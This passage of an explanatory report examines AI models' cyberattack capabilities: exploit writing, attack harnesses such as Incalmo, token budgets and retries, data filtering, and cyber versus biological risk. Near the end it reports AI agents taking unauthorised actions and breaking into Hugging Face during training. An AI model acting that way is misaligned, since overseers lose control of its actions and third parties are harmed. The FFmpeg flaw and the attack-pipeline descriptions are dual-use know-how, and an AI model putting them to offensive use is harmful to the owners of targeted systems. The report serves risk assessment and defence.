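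This resembles the throughput uplift that Google DeepMind's researchers described. It can still cause serious harm, because a cheap system that keeps trying thousands of targets will find more vulnerable ones before their owners patch them.

On 26 November, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions to millions of people, detected an attack on its systems. It took several online services down as a precaution, and they were still offline five days later. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that payments continued as normal and that the department had no evidence that personal details had been compromised. Investigators were still checking whether the attackers had viewed or removed any data. Some people could not attend appointments or update their records, and the department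 said it would not penalise them.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the cyberattack on the British government was AI-enabled. He first said that its speed and nature indicated this, and then that the government was confirming it. He did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). His office said only, that same day, that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools.

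Canada made a similar claim about its own networks on the same day. According to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*, neither government has shown its evidence. The claims may well be right, but speed is weak evidence of AI because ordinary automated scripts are also fast. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the attackers used Claude, and Anthropic could see what they asked it to do. Victims mostly see the traffic that reaches their systems, which may not show whether AI produced it.

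## Do cyber skills come with general ability, or are they trained in?

Much of a model's hacking skill probably comes with its programming skill, because finding a flaw and fixing one take nearly the same abilities. Programming skill is a less certain explanation for the exploits that models wrote in 2026. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to write exploits, but it has not said in any detail what it did train the model on, so it may have trained the model on hacking directly. A developer could leave out that kind of training, but not programming, which is a large part of what its customers pay for.

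### How programming skill becomes attack skill

To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, work out what the program will do with unusual input, and run it to check. Developers already train models in these skills for ordinary software work such as debugging, which involves reading the code, guessing at the cause of a crash and testing the guess. A model that gets better at debugging should therefore get better at finding security flaws, even if nobody intended it to.

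*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video. In one common video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table recording which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table can't hold a number above 65,535, which FFmpeg also uses to mean "no slice". The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. This causes no trouble in ordinary videos, which have only a handful of slices per frame. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty place in the table as part of that slice and writes data outside the memory it should be using.

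Spotting this takes some knowledge of how programs store numbers and the patience to check what happens at an extreme value, both of which good programmers have. The original mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. Human reviewers missed it for 16 years, and so did researchers who fed FFmpeg millions of randomly generated files to make it crash. Mythos Preview found it while running in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming product, after essentially being asked to find a vulnerability.

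Writing an exploit has less in common with everyday programming than finding a bug does. An attacker often has to arrange a program's memory so that a stray write lands somewhere useful, which few programmers ever need to do. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. A model can also be good at finding bugs without being good at exploiting them. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real, but the model almost never managed to write an exploit by itself.

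A gap like this can close suddenly even when the underlying skills improve steadily. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and every one of them has to work. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete the exploit in

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

of its attempts. If it improves to 90% per step, it will complete the exploit in

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, but the same effect appears in most long tasks. The sharp rise in exploit success from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic trained the newer model to write exploits.

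### What "explicitly" leaves open

In Anthropic's technical post accompanying the announcement of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They added that the improvements that made the model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

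The word "explicitly" means this claim rules out only a deliberate effort to produce a model that could exploit zero-days. Other parts of the training could still have included security material. The internet text that models learn from includes bug reports, published exploits and solutions to hacking competitions. Ordinary software tasks can involve security too. For example, a model might have to reproduce a crash and then repair the flaw behind it, and reproducing the crash is also the first part of an attack. A developer could train a model on thousands of such tasks and accurately describe this as training in code.

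The system card leaves open whether Anthropic trained the model on hacking tasks. Anthropic lists the training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then describes substantial further training to make the model an assistant with the values the company wants. This description doesn't mention hacking tasks.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, left out "explicitly" and reported that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security-related tasks. That may be true, but Anthropic didn't claim that in its post.

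Anthropic also has some reason to prefer its own account, because a company looks less responsible for a dangerous skill it discovered in its model than for one it trained the model to have. The claim may still be true, but outsiders can't see the training data, so they have to take the company's word for it.

### The case for direct training

The rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best when a program can score the attempts, because the developer can then run huge numbers of them without paying people to grade them.

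Hacking suits this method very well because open-source software offers almost endless material to practise on, and checking an attack is far easier than devising one. For example, a standard tool can detect when a program has misused its memory. In ExploitBench (Cheng et al.), software checks all 16 steps of an exploit with no human or AI judge. It replays the more advanced steps with the memory arranged differently each time, so a model can't pass by writing in an address it has seen. Anyone with a test this reliable could also use its scores to train a model.

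Anthropic already had much of what it would need to train Claude on hacking tasks. It trained models as programming agents, which requires harnesses and isolated environments, and it had tested Claude on hacking challenges for years. Turning some of those tests into training tasks would have been a natural next step. This kind of training has produced rapid gains in competition mathematics and programming, so it could explain a sudden jump in exploit writing. But this is speculation from outside the company, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic did it.

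The system card contains some evidence for a more general cause. Anthropic's index of overall capability also rose faster than its earlier trend with Mythos Preview, though the size of the acceleration varied a lot with the choice of tests and methods. The company traced the acceleration to specific advances by human researchers but did not say what those advances were. One of them could have been a better way of doing reinforcement learning.

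The two explanations also overlap, because direct training on hacking would still depend on programming skill. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that occasionally succeeds, and a model that programs badly would almost never produce a working exploit. The disagreement is about whether a model that programs well needs that extra training to become a dangerous attacker.

### Evidence from other models

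The explanations lead to different expectations about models other than Mythos Preview:

| Models | If hacking comes with general ability | If it takes direct training |
|---|---|---|
| From other developers | Models that program equally well should hack about equally well | Models that program equally well could differ widely at hacking |
| Smaller | They should lag in hacking about as much as in programming | A small model trained on hacking could beat a larger one that wasn't |
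| Open-weight | They should catch up in hacking as they catch up in programming | They could catch up abruptly once someone builds the training tasks |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos Preview, and Astra later achieved more. General progress is a simple explanation for strong hacking skill appearing at two companies within months. But both companies could have started training on hacking at about the same time, and neither has published enough to rule that out.

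Other developers' models did much worse than Anthropic's on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of complete attacks. According to figures Epoch AI collected, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. Evidently, a capable general model can't always carry out a whole attack. The gap would be good evidence for direct training if all four models were equally good at programming and at long tasks. Without a comparison of those skills, the two models that scored zero may simply have been weaker overall.

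Evidence about smaller models is limited, since AISLE's claim about them concerns only recognising known flaws. Anthropic has run its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-level scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as the more expensive Opus 4.6, and each reached the third level only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control of the program, on ten targets. The similar results for Sonnet and Opus fit either explanation, because the two models were probably similar in both programming skill and training.

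Evidence from open-weight models doesn't show which explanation is right either. Their lag of roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks could reflect slower progress in programming or a delay in copying the cyber training. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, but someone who thinks cyber skills are trained in directly could make the same forecast.

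The longer trend is some evidence that cyber skills come with general ability. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in a field where cyber performance was "already rapidly improving". In Anthropic's tests on smart contracts, the simulated money its best models could steal doubled about every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5, and has doubled about every 0.7 months since. Dollar totals are a crude measure, but growth across several models is hard to explain by a single decision to add hacking tasks to Mythos Preview's training. Anthropic could still have added such tasks gradually.

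The public evidence supports the claim that a strong programming model will be good at finding flaws, but it can't show whether Mythos Preview needed direct training to write its exploits. Researchers could investigate this by training two copies of the same model on software tasks, removing everything related to security from one copy's training, and comparing how well they hack. A developer would have to run this experiment at close to frontier scale, since weaker models rarely complete exploits.

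### Removing dangerous biology from training data

Researchers have run a similar experiment in biology. A model learns most of its facts from the enormous collection of text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. If developers remove dangerous material from that text, the model may never learn it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch. The models were small by frontier standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. The researchers listed terms typical of dangerous biology and flagged documents containing at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the text in the main stage of pretraining. A looser one used a trained classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. The filtering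 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a version that made models assess each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

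The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. The researchers conceded that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, but they thought collecting good training text might be the greater obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create.

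Anthropic got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33% relative reduction in harmful capability, with no loss of useful abilities. An unofficial summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the underlying accuracies as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, as it does on questions with four options, the reduction is

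(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

The unfiltered model scored less than nine percentage points above chance, so there was little dangerous knowledge to remove. The result shows that filtering can work, but gives little idea of how much knowledge it would remove from a frontier model.

Filtering is also becoming more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced unwanted abilities just as much and did less damage to other abilities.

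Companies have begun to use such methods but publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the large developers could certainly afford this work but were "incredibly secretive" about whether they did it.

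A filtered model can still use information it is given. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web might find such a passage by itself. A much more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was trained on, but tests on small models can't show how often that would happen.

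### Could a filter separate hacking from programming?

O'Brien and colleagues say researchers could apply their method to other subjects. They suspect it works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It seems to work less well on broad tendencies, such as producing toxic language.

Part of hacking is precise knowledge. Published exploits, malware and guides to defeating particular protections make up a small share of the internet, and a filter could remove many of them from training data. A model that had never seen this material would probably be worse at writing exploits, at least at first.

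The ability to find flaws is harder to remove. Mythos Preview did not learn to notice the problem in FFmpeg from a small set of documents. It needed to know how programs store numbers, and a model without that knowledge would be a poor programmer. Choosing keywords for filtering training data would also be difficult. "Pathogen" is a useful keyword because most documents don't contain it, but "memory", "pointer" and "overflow" appear throughout ordinary programming manuals.

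The filter would also remove material that defenders want. Models learn to write secure code partly from descriptions of insecure code, so a model that had never read about vulnerabilities might put more of them into the software it writes. This could affect nearly everyone who uses the model for programming, whereas filtering biology data would mainly affect scientists who work on related subjects.

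A model can also relearn hacking by experiment more easily than biology, because it can test its attempts without a laboratory. Mythos Preview's exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine used a technique with no public description, which suggests that a strong model can work out some methods for itself. Filtering training data would therefore probably limit capability less in cyber than in biology, and would hinder exploit writing more than flaw finding. Removing individual tokens might make the tradeoff more acceptable, but developers would have to test the effect on programming ability before relying on it.

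### Preparing before the model exists

If hacking skill comes with programming skill, a company that wants to sell a good programming model can't avoid building one that is also good at hacking. It can still decide who may use the model and what to block, but the model will already have the skill once it is trained, so the company has to prepare before training ends.

Mythos Preview shows how little time there may be. Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use, because it was concerned that the model might damage the company's systems. It made an early version available to staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. In March, Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting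 them. This was accurate for Opus 4.6, but it was not true of Mythos Preview, which some staff could already use.

During such a period, outside defenders may not know what is coming, and the developer has to protect the model from theft and its own network from the model. Tests during training can give some warning, especially if they score the steps of an exploit separately. In the ten-step example, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time would almost always fail a test that counts only complete exploits, so it would look much safer than it is.

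If strong hacking skill does require direct training, developers could leave hacking tasks out of the training. This could make their models less useful to defenders, and it would restrain only the companies that chose to do it. The tasks and software for such training would probably be much cheaper to create than a large model, so another group could take a good open-weight programming model and train it to attack. A developer planning to publish such a model would need to consider what other people could train it to do, as well as what it could do at release.

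## How much elicitation does it take to reveal cyber skills?

The strongest models of 2026 can carry out long attacks with simple software around them and no specialist toolkit. They need a large number of tokens, though, and a test that stops them early can miss much of what they can do. Weaker models depend far more on the tools people build for them.

Elicitation can mislead in either direction. If testers put in too little effort, they may judge a dangerous model safe. If specialists spend months building tools around a model, their results may show what a government could do with it but not what an ordinary criminal could.

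Anthropic's 2023 biology tests involved 150 hours of probing. Before that began, Anthropic and specialists with decades of experience had to work out which information was dangerous, how someone could combine it, and how accurate it would have to be. Judging the answers also took expertise, because a harmful plan usually depends on many correct pieces of information.

### Incalmo

Early cyber tests also seemed to need expert help. In *Incalmo*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first let models attack simulated networks by typing commands, with instructions that an expert at a leading AI developer helped write. Even so, on the networks the team analysed most closely, 47–90% of the models' commands were irrelevant to the attack, and the models often got the relevant ones wrong. In one attempt, a model ran 108 commands and built up a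 record of 54,000 tokens, much of it useless detail. The researchers thought such long records made it hard for a model to keep to a plan.

The Incalmo toolkit leaves the planning to the model but handles most of the execution. The model writes a short program that selects from five tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching for information, and stealing data. Conventional software then carries out the task. To move to a particular server, for example, the software looks for a route, searches a library of known exploits for one that fits, runs it, and installs a program that keeps control of the machine. Incalmo also keeps a database of what the attack has discovered, which the model can query.

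One test network was modeled on the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Claude Sonnet 4 used Incalmo to scan the network and break into a web server, but that server was a dead end. It then broke into another, found login credentials stored there in plain text, and used them to reach the databases. Finally, it copied the data out through a web server.

Singer and colleagues gave each set-up five attempts per network and counted a success if any attempt reached at least one of the targets.

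| Set-up | Networks with a success |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 typing its own commands | 3 of 40 |
| Sonnet 4 with Incalmo | 37 of 40 |
| Ten different models with Incalmo | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| The same ten models without the five high-level tasks | 0 of 10 for every model |
| Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo, but carrying out all five tasks itself | 0 of 3 |

With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 28 of the 40 networks, although it captured every target on only 9. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model usage.

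The ten models without the high-level tasks still had 19 ready-made smaller actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular flaw, but they failed anyway. Supplying correct commands was therefore not enough. Incalmo supplied working attack methods and a way of organising them that the models lacked, so the score of 37 out of 40 measures the model and the toolkit together, not just a skill the model already had.

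That distinction matters less to an attacker, who can download Incalmo's public code. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and Incalmo used only known flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs with cyber toolkits can conduct multistage cyber operations* (2025), which describes an earlier version, says that the researchers built some of the tools with the test scenarios in mind. Attackers would need to add other tools to threaten real networks.

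### Did such toolkits become obsolete?

In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that some of the planning help in a toolkit like Incalmo "may become obsolete". It expected models to get better at extended thinking (working through a problem at length before acting), which would make them better at cyber tasks "out of the box".

Events in 2026 largely confirmed this. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step corporate range with a standard agent program, common security tools and context compaction, and it had to choose its own commands and keep track of its own plan. Compaction addresses the same problem as Incalmo's database, but it is a general method that works just as well for programming. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes AISI's techniques as deliberately simple. For other benchmarks run under almost the same protocol, AISI used its testing software's default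 compaction method. Anthropic likewise needed only Claude Code to find the old FFmpeg flaw with Mythos Preview.

AISI's range differs from the networks in the Incalmo study, so this does not test the prediction directly. Nobody appears to have published results for Mythos Preview on the Incalmo networks with and without the toolkit. The toolkit might still help a strong model work faster or more reliably. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a basic harness for research on automated attacks, cites reports that minimal harnesses work well for frontier models in cybersecurity and that added structure helps smaller models attack networks with several machines.

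### Buying capability with tokens

A model in a simple harness still needs a large token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the corporate range with fewer than 30 million tokens. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested was still improving at the 100 million token limit. The newer checkpoint levelled off within that limit, at a high average but short of all 32 steps, so a larger budget might not have helped it much.

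The token budget also changes the results of shorter tests. AISI estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI used tests with the smaller budget to estimate that task length was doubling every 4.7 months. With the larger budget, the trend among models released over the past year is about 60% steeper.

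More tokens bring diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which it produced with Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points from a 25-fold increase. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to

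50 million × 25 = 1.25 billion tokens.

An attacker can buy tokens without knowing anything about hacking. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Those prices are for models released up to November 2025, and newer models may cost more. Even so, $60 is far less than the wages of a specialist who could build something like Incalmo.

The same spending would not have produced this result a year or two earlier, because making good use of a large budget is a skill that newer models have gained. Older models tended to get stuck, lose track of what they had done, or repeat their mistakes, so a longer run mostly just cost more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early on the corporate range, at a low score. This suggests that Sonnet 4, an older model, would probably not have done much better on the Incalmo networks with more than 75 minutes per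 attempt.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Some security practitioners think the attention to new models is misplaced. In *Mythos*, an article for the training organisation SANS, O'Connor and Roccia argue that "the harness matters more than the model" and that an older model in a good harness could already do what Mythos Preview does. They cite a paper in which, by their account, a mid-level open-weight model in a custom harness found ten zero-days in Chrome.

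Neither author had used Mythos Preview. They also concede that it greatly reduces the engineering needed, which is most of what people mean by saying that cyber skills need little elicitation. If an attacker once needed a skilled team to build the harness and now needs only a standard product, many more people can attack.

To separate the model's effect from the harness's, researchers have to hold one constant and vary the other. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one mid-level model in five harnesses on 33 Cybench challenges. The model solved between 7 and 15, depending on the harness. A system in which four harnesses ran at once and shared their findings solved 19.

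The harness can clearly matter, but these results don't favour specialised engineering. The two harnesses that solved 15 challenges used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both ordinary programming products. The one that solved 7 used a framework made for security work. It limited each run to 100 turns and issued only 386 commands in total, compared with 8,370 for Claude Code, so it may have done badly partly because it stopped too soon. With one run per challenge, some of the smaller gaps could also be chance. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company with a commercial interest in such systems. They chose a mid-level model partly because a frontier model would have solved so many of the easier challenges that the harnesses would have looked more alike.

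AISI's range tests come closer to holding the harness constant. With similar simple software, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the corporate range in ten attempts, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in six. But in the Incalmo study, adding the toolkit made far more difference than changing the model. The practitioners' view therefore fits the older models in that study better than the strongest models of 2026.

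Studies of ordinary programming suggest that harnesses still matter for newer models, but they disagree about how much. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied less, from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites much larger gaps for newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Testing even a fairly recent model in an unsuitable harness can apparently greatly understate its skill.

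There may be no single best harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared several on programming tasks and found that none was consistently best, and that which of two harnesses worked better could depend on the model. Testers who use a harness that suited last year's model may therefore underestimate this year's model.

The information testers provide can matter as much as the software. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a specialised harness for attacking web applications, which produced working exploits for 4 of 25 applications, and for 10 when the researchers told it where the flaw was. An attacker who starts with only the name of a target should therefore expect to succeed less often.

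### The arithmetic of trying again

An attacker can also run the same model several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The first version of Mythos Preview finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts. Taking p as 0.3, five attempts give

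1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%,

and ten give

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

So repeated attempts can make an attack that usually fails almost certain to succeed at least once, with no improvement in the model or harness. But ten attempts are too few to estimate p precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be only 30% in five attempts and 52% in ten.

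Treating attempts as independent also overstates the benefit of repeating them. A model that can always break into 30% of networks and never into the others would succeed in 30% of first attempts, but running it ten times on each network would not break into any more of them. Real cases probably fall between these extremes, since some failures come from an unlucky early choice and others from a skill the model lacks.

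Each attempt also has to be long enough. No model has finished the corporate range with fewer than 30 million tokens, and an attacker who divided 100 million among ten attempts would have only 10 million for each. Outside cyber, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models generally gained less than older ones from dividing a fixed budget among several attempts, on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. On the mathematics test, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

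Repeated attempts are most useful when a computer can check which one worked. The harness in *Ulysses* accepts an exploit only if it detects the intended effect, regardless of the model's own assessment. An attacker can run the same kind of check on a private copy of a program, where nobody sees the failures. They can leave the model running overnight, automatically discard a hundred broken exploits, and keep the one that works. AISI suspects that extra computing time helps most in fields such as cyber, where a model can check its work and recover from mistakes, and less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable.

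Feedback is slow in biology. A model can write ten laboratory protocols in minutes, but someone has to grow cells or assemble DNA to find out which ones work. If each try took two weeks, five tries in a row would take ten weeks, and running them side by side would require more equipment and people. A failure may also reveal little, because a sound protocol can fail if the person doing the work makes a mistake. Even with unlimited tries over eight weeks, most of the 153 novices in the laboratory trial did not complete the core tasks.

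### How much of the claim holds

The strongest models need little engineering to reveal their cyber skills, but they need a lot of computing time. In AISI's tests, a simple harness and a clear goal were enough for a complete attack on a weakly defended network, and the later Zero Energy tests extended this result to a better-defended one. A developer that stopped testing at 2 million tokens could conclude that a model was far from dangerous, even though a patient user with a modest budget could get much more from it.

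The testers also had permission to attack, and some tests used models with their safeguards switched off. For members of the public, safeguards may block access to skills that a model has. When O'Connor and Roccia tried Claude Fable, a public model that they describe as comparable to Mythos but with safeguards, even small security questions often caused it to hand over to a weaker model. An attacker would have to get around such restrictions or use an open-weight model.

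Weaker open-weight models may need more help from a harness, but only one group has to build a good one and publish it. With the Incalmo harness, even small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on most of the ten networks where larger models without it had nearly always failed. An open-weight model's score in a simple harness at release is therefore a poor guide to what attackers might do with it a year later.

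## How does the cyber danger differ from the biological one?

Cyberattacks need only computers, so they are common, but most do limited damage that victims can repair. A biological attack also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Such attacks are very rare, but a contagious agent could kill millions of people before anyone could stop it. A model can carry out a cyberattack that nobody requested, but it would still need people or machines to do the physical work of a biological attack.

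### Materials and motives

Unlike a software exploit, a biological design has to be made in a laboratory before it can be used. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes a small biotech company that used AI in 2026 to redesign the outer coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry DNA into the brain cells of mice. The design work took months, and manufacturing and animal testing were probably the most expensive steps. The article, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI already helps moderately skilled people modify existing viruses, but that they still can't make one without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain.

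Some of those supplies are easy to get. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In January 2026, when he wrote the essay, no US federal rule required suppliers to screen orders for pathogens. An attacker would still have to turn the DNA into a working virus, and Amodei thinks the whole process would probably take weeks or months even with a model's guidance.

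Hacking attracts far more people and groups than biological weapons do, partly because it is profitable. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan mentioned Voidlink, a ransomware operation from early 2026 that may have been the work of one person, with code written by an AI system. He said North Korea hacks mainly for money, while terrorists and probably cartels would have more reason to cause disruption. States also break into networks to spy.

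Few groups have used biological weapons, even though the technical barriers seem low and deterrence seems weak. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop in April that the near-total absence of such attacks has "no good explanation". Attackers may expect explosives or chemicals to work better, or the taboo may be stronger than people assume.

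If the barriers are low, something other than lack of skill has been stopping attackers, and a model that supplies the skill might change little. That isn't reassuring, because nobody knows what has been stopping them or whether it will last. Terrorists' use of AI so far fits the idea that they prefer familiar weapons. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants using several AI tools, including for the design of explosive devices.

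### Damage, recovery and defence

Amodei ranks cyber below biology partly because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and would "certainly not" do so "at the scale of biological attacks". He thinks some biological agents could kill millions if someone released them in a way that maximized their spread.

Cyberattacks can still threaten lives. Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, is particularly worried about hospitals, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Other former officials told Axios that a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one large one if they wiped data or shut down companies on an unprecedented scale. Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that US agencies say has been infiltrating American infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them later. Its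 targets included ports and the control systems for energy and water.

Victims can usually undo more of the damage from a cyberattack than from a biological one. An organisation with good backups can wipe its machines and restore its files, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) counts this kind of resilience among defenders' structural advantages. But it can't take back stolen secrets or revive a patient who died while a hospital's systems were down. A contagious pathogen is harder to recover from because it keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Amodei expects much of the harm to come before the response, unless the response is extremely fast.

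Defenders can in principle move faster against cyber threats than against biological ones. A software company can copy a patch to a million computers at almost no cost, while a health service has to obtain a vaccine and give it to each person. *The pessimist* (2026), by the blogger manton, quotes a post in which Amodei worries that capable models might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei's example was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

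In practice, many patches arrive late. Lucas Nelson, a cybersecurity investor quoted in CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, says AI is finding flaws exponentially faster while "remediation still moves at human speed". Browsers can more or less force users to update, but Buchanan told ChinaTalk that some infrastructure systems run for months or years without interruption, so their operators can't stop every week to install a fix. Other programs have no one left to write fixes because the company that made them has closed or ended support.

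Network defenders also have the advantage of designing the networks that attackers target. An electricity company, for example, can disconnect the network that runs its equipment from the one its office staff use. Buchanan and Sulmeyer both consider this precaution effective and say too few organisations take it. A public health agency can't redesign the human body in the same way. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a RAND report, says that biology currently gives attackers a distinct advantage. Defenders still have more resources, such as funding and access to open science, but cheaper biotechnology could reduce that lead.

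### How soon the harm shows

Signs of harm also appear sooner with cyber misuse than with biological misuse. By late 2025, Anthropic had documented an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude for much of the work. A ransomware attack is obvious to the victim within hours, although a spy who wants to stay in a network will try to avoid detection.

Biology has no comparable record, and the most suggestive evidence is hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users who had hidden their countries asked Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson collects the reactions of specialists, who disagreed widely. One dismissed some of the work as basic research. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary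 biologist at MIT, saw no evidence of an imminent attack but was very worried by the trend. Wain-Hobson thinks the concealment deserved more attention. That seems fair, since honest researchers would normally have little reason to hide their location.

Progress in models' biological skills is also harder to detect. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that spotting a jump would typically take slow, expensive laboratory experiments.

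### Attacks that nobody requested

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about Astra identifies two routes to severe cyber harm. In the first, a malicious user gets the model to exploit unknown flaws in important systems or to attack well-defended targets. In the second, the model takes unauthorised actions on its own. OpenAI says the second route applies during its own development work as well as after release.

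Vetting customers therefore isn't enough, because a model may have tools and a route to a network while it is still in training, before anyone outside the company can use it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

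The second route has only a partial counterpart in biology, because a biological protocol has no effect until someone carries it out. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one, or made or released a pathogen.

One way a model could get around this is to use machines. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) predicts that agents will increasingly coordinate biological software and automated equipment across whole projects. But people built and supplied the robotic laboratory GPT-5 used, and making a protein is a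 much narrower task than making and releasing a virus.

Amodei argues that an AI system might instead manipulate or pay people to act for it in the physical world, since people already do plenty of work for clients they have never met. Someone might carry out one step without knowing its purpose. But each additional person or supplier might ask questions, an obstacle that a model doesn't face when it breaks into a server.

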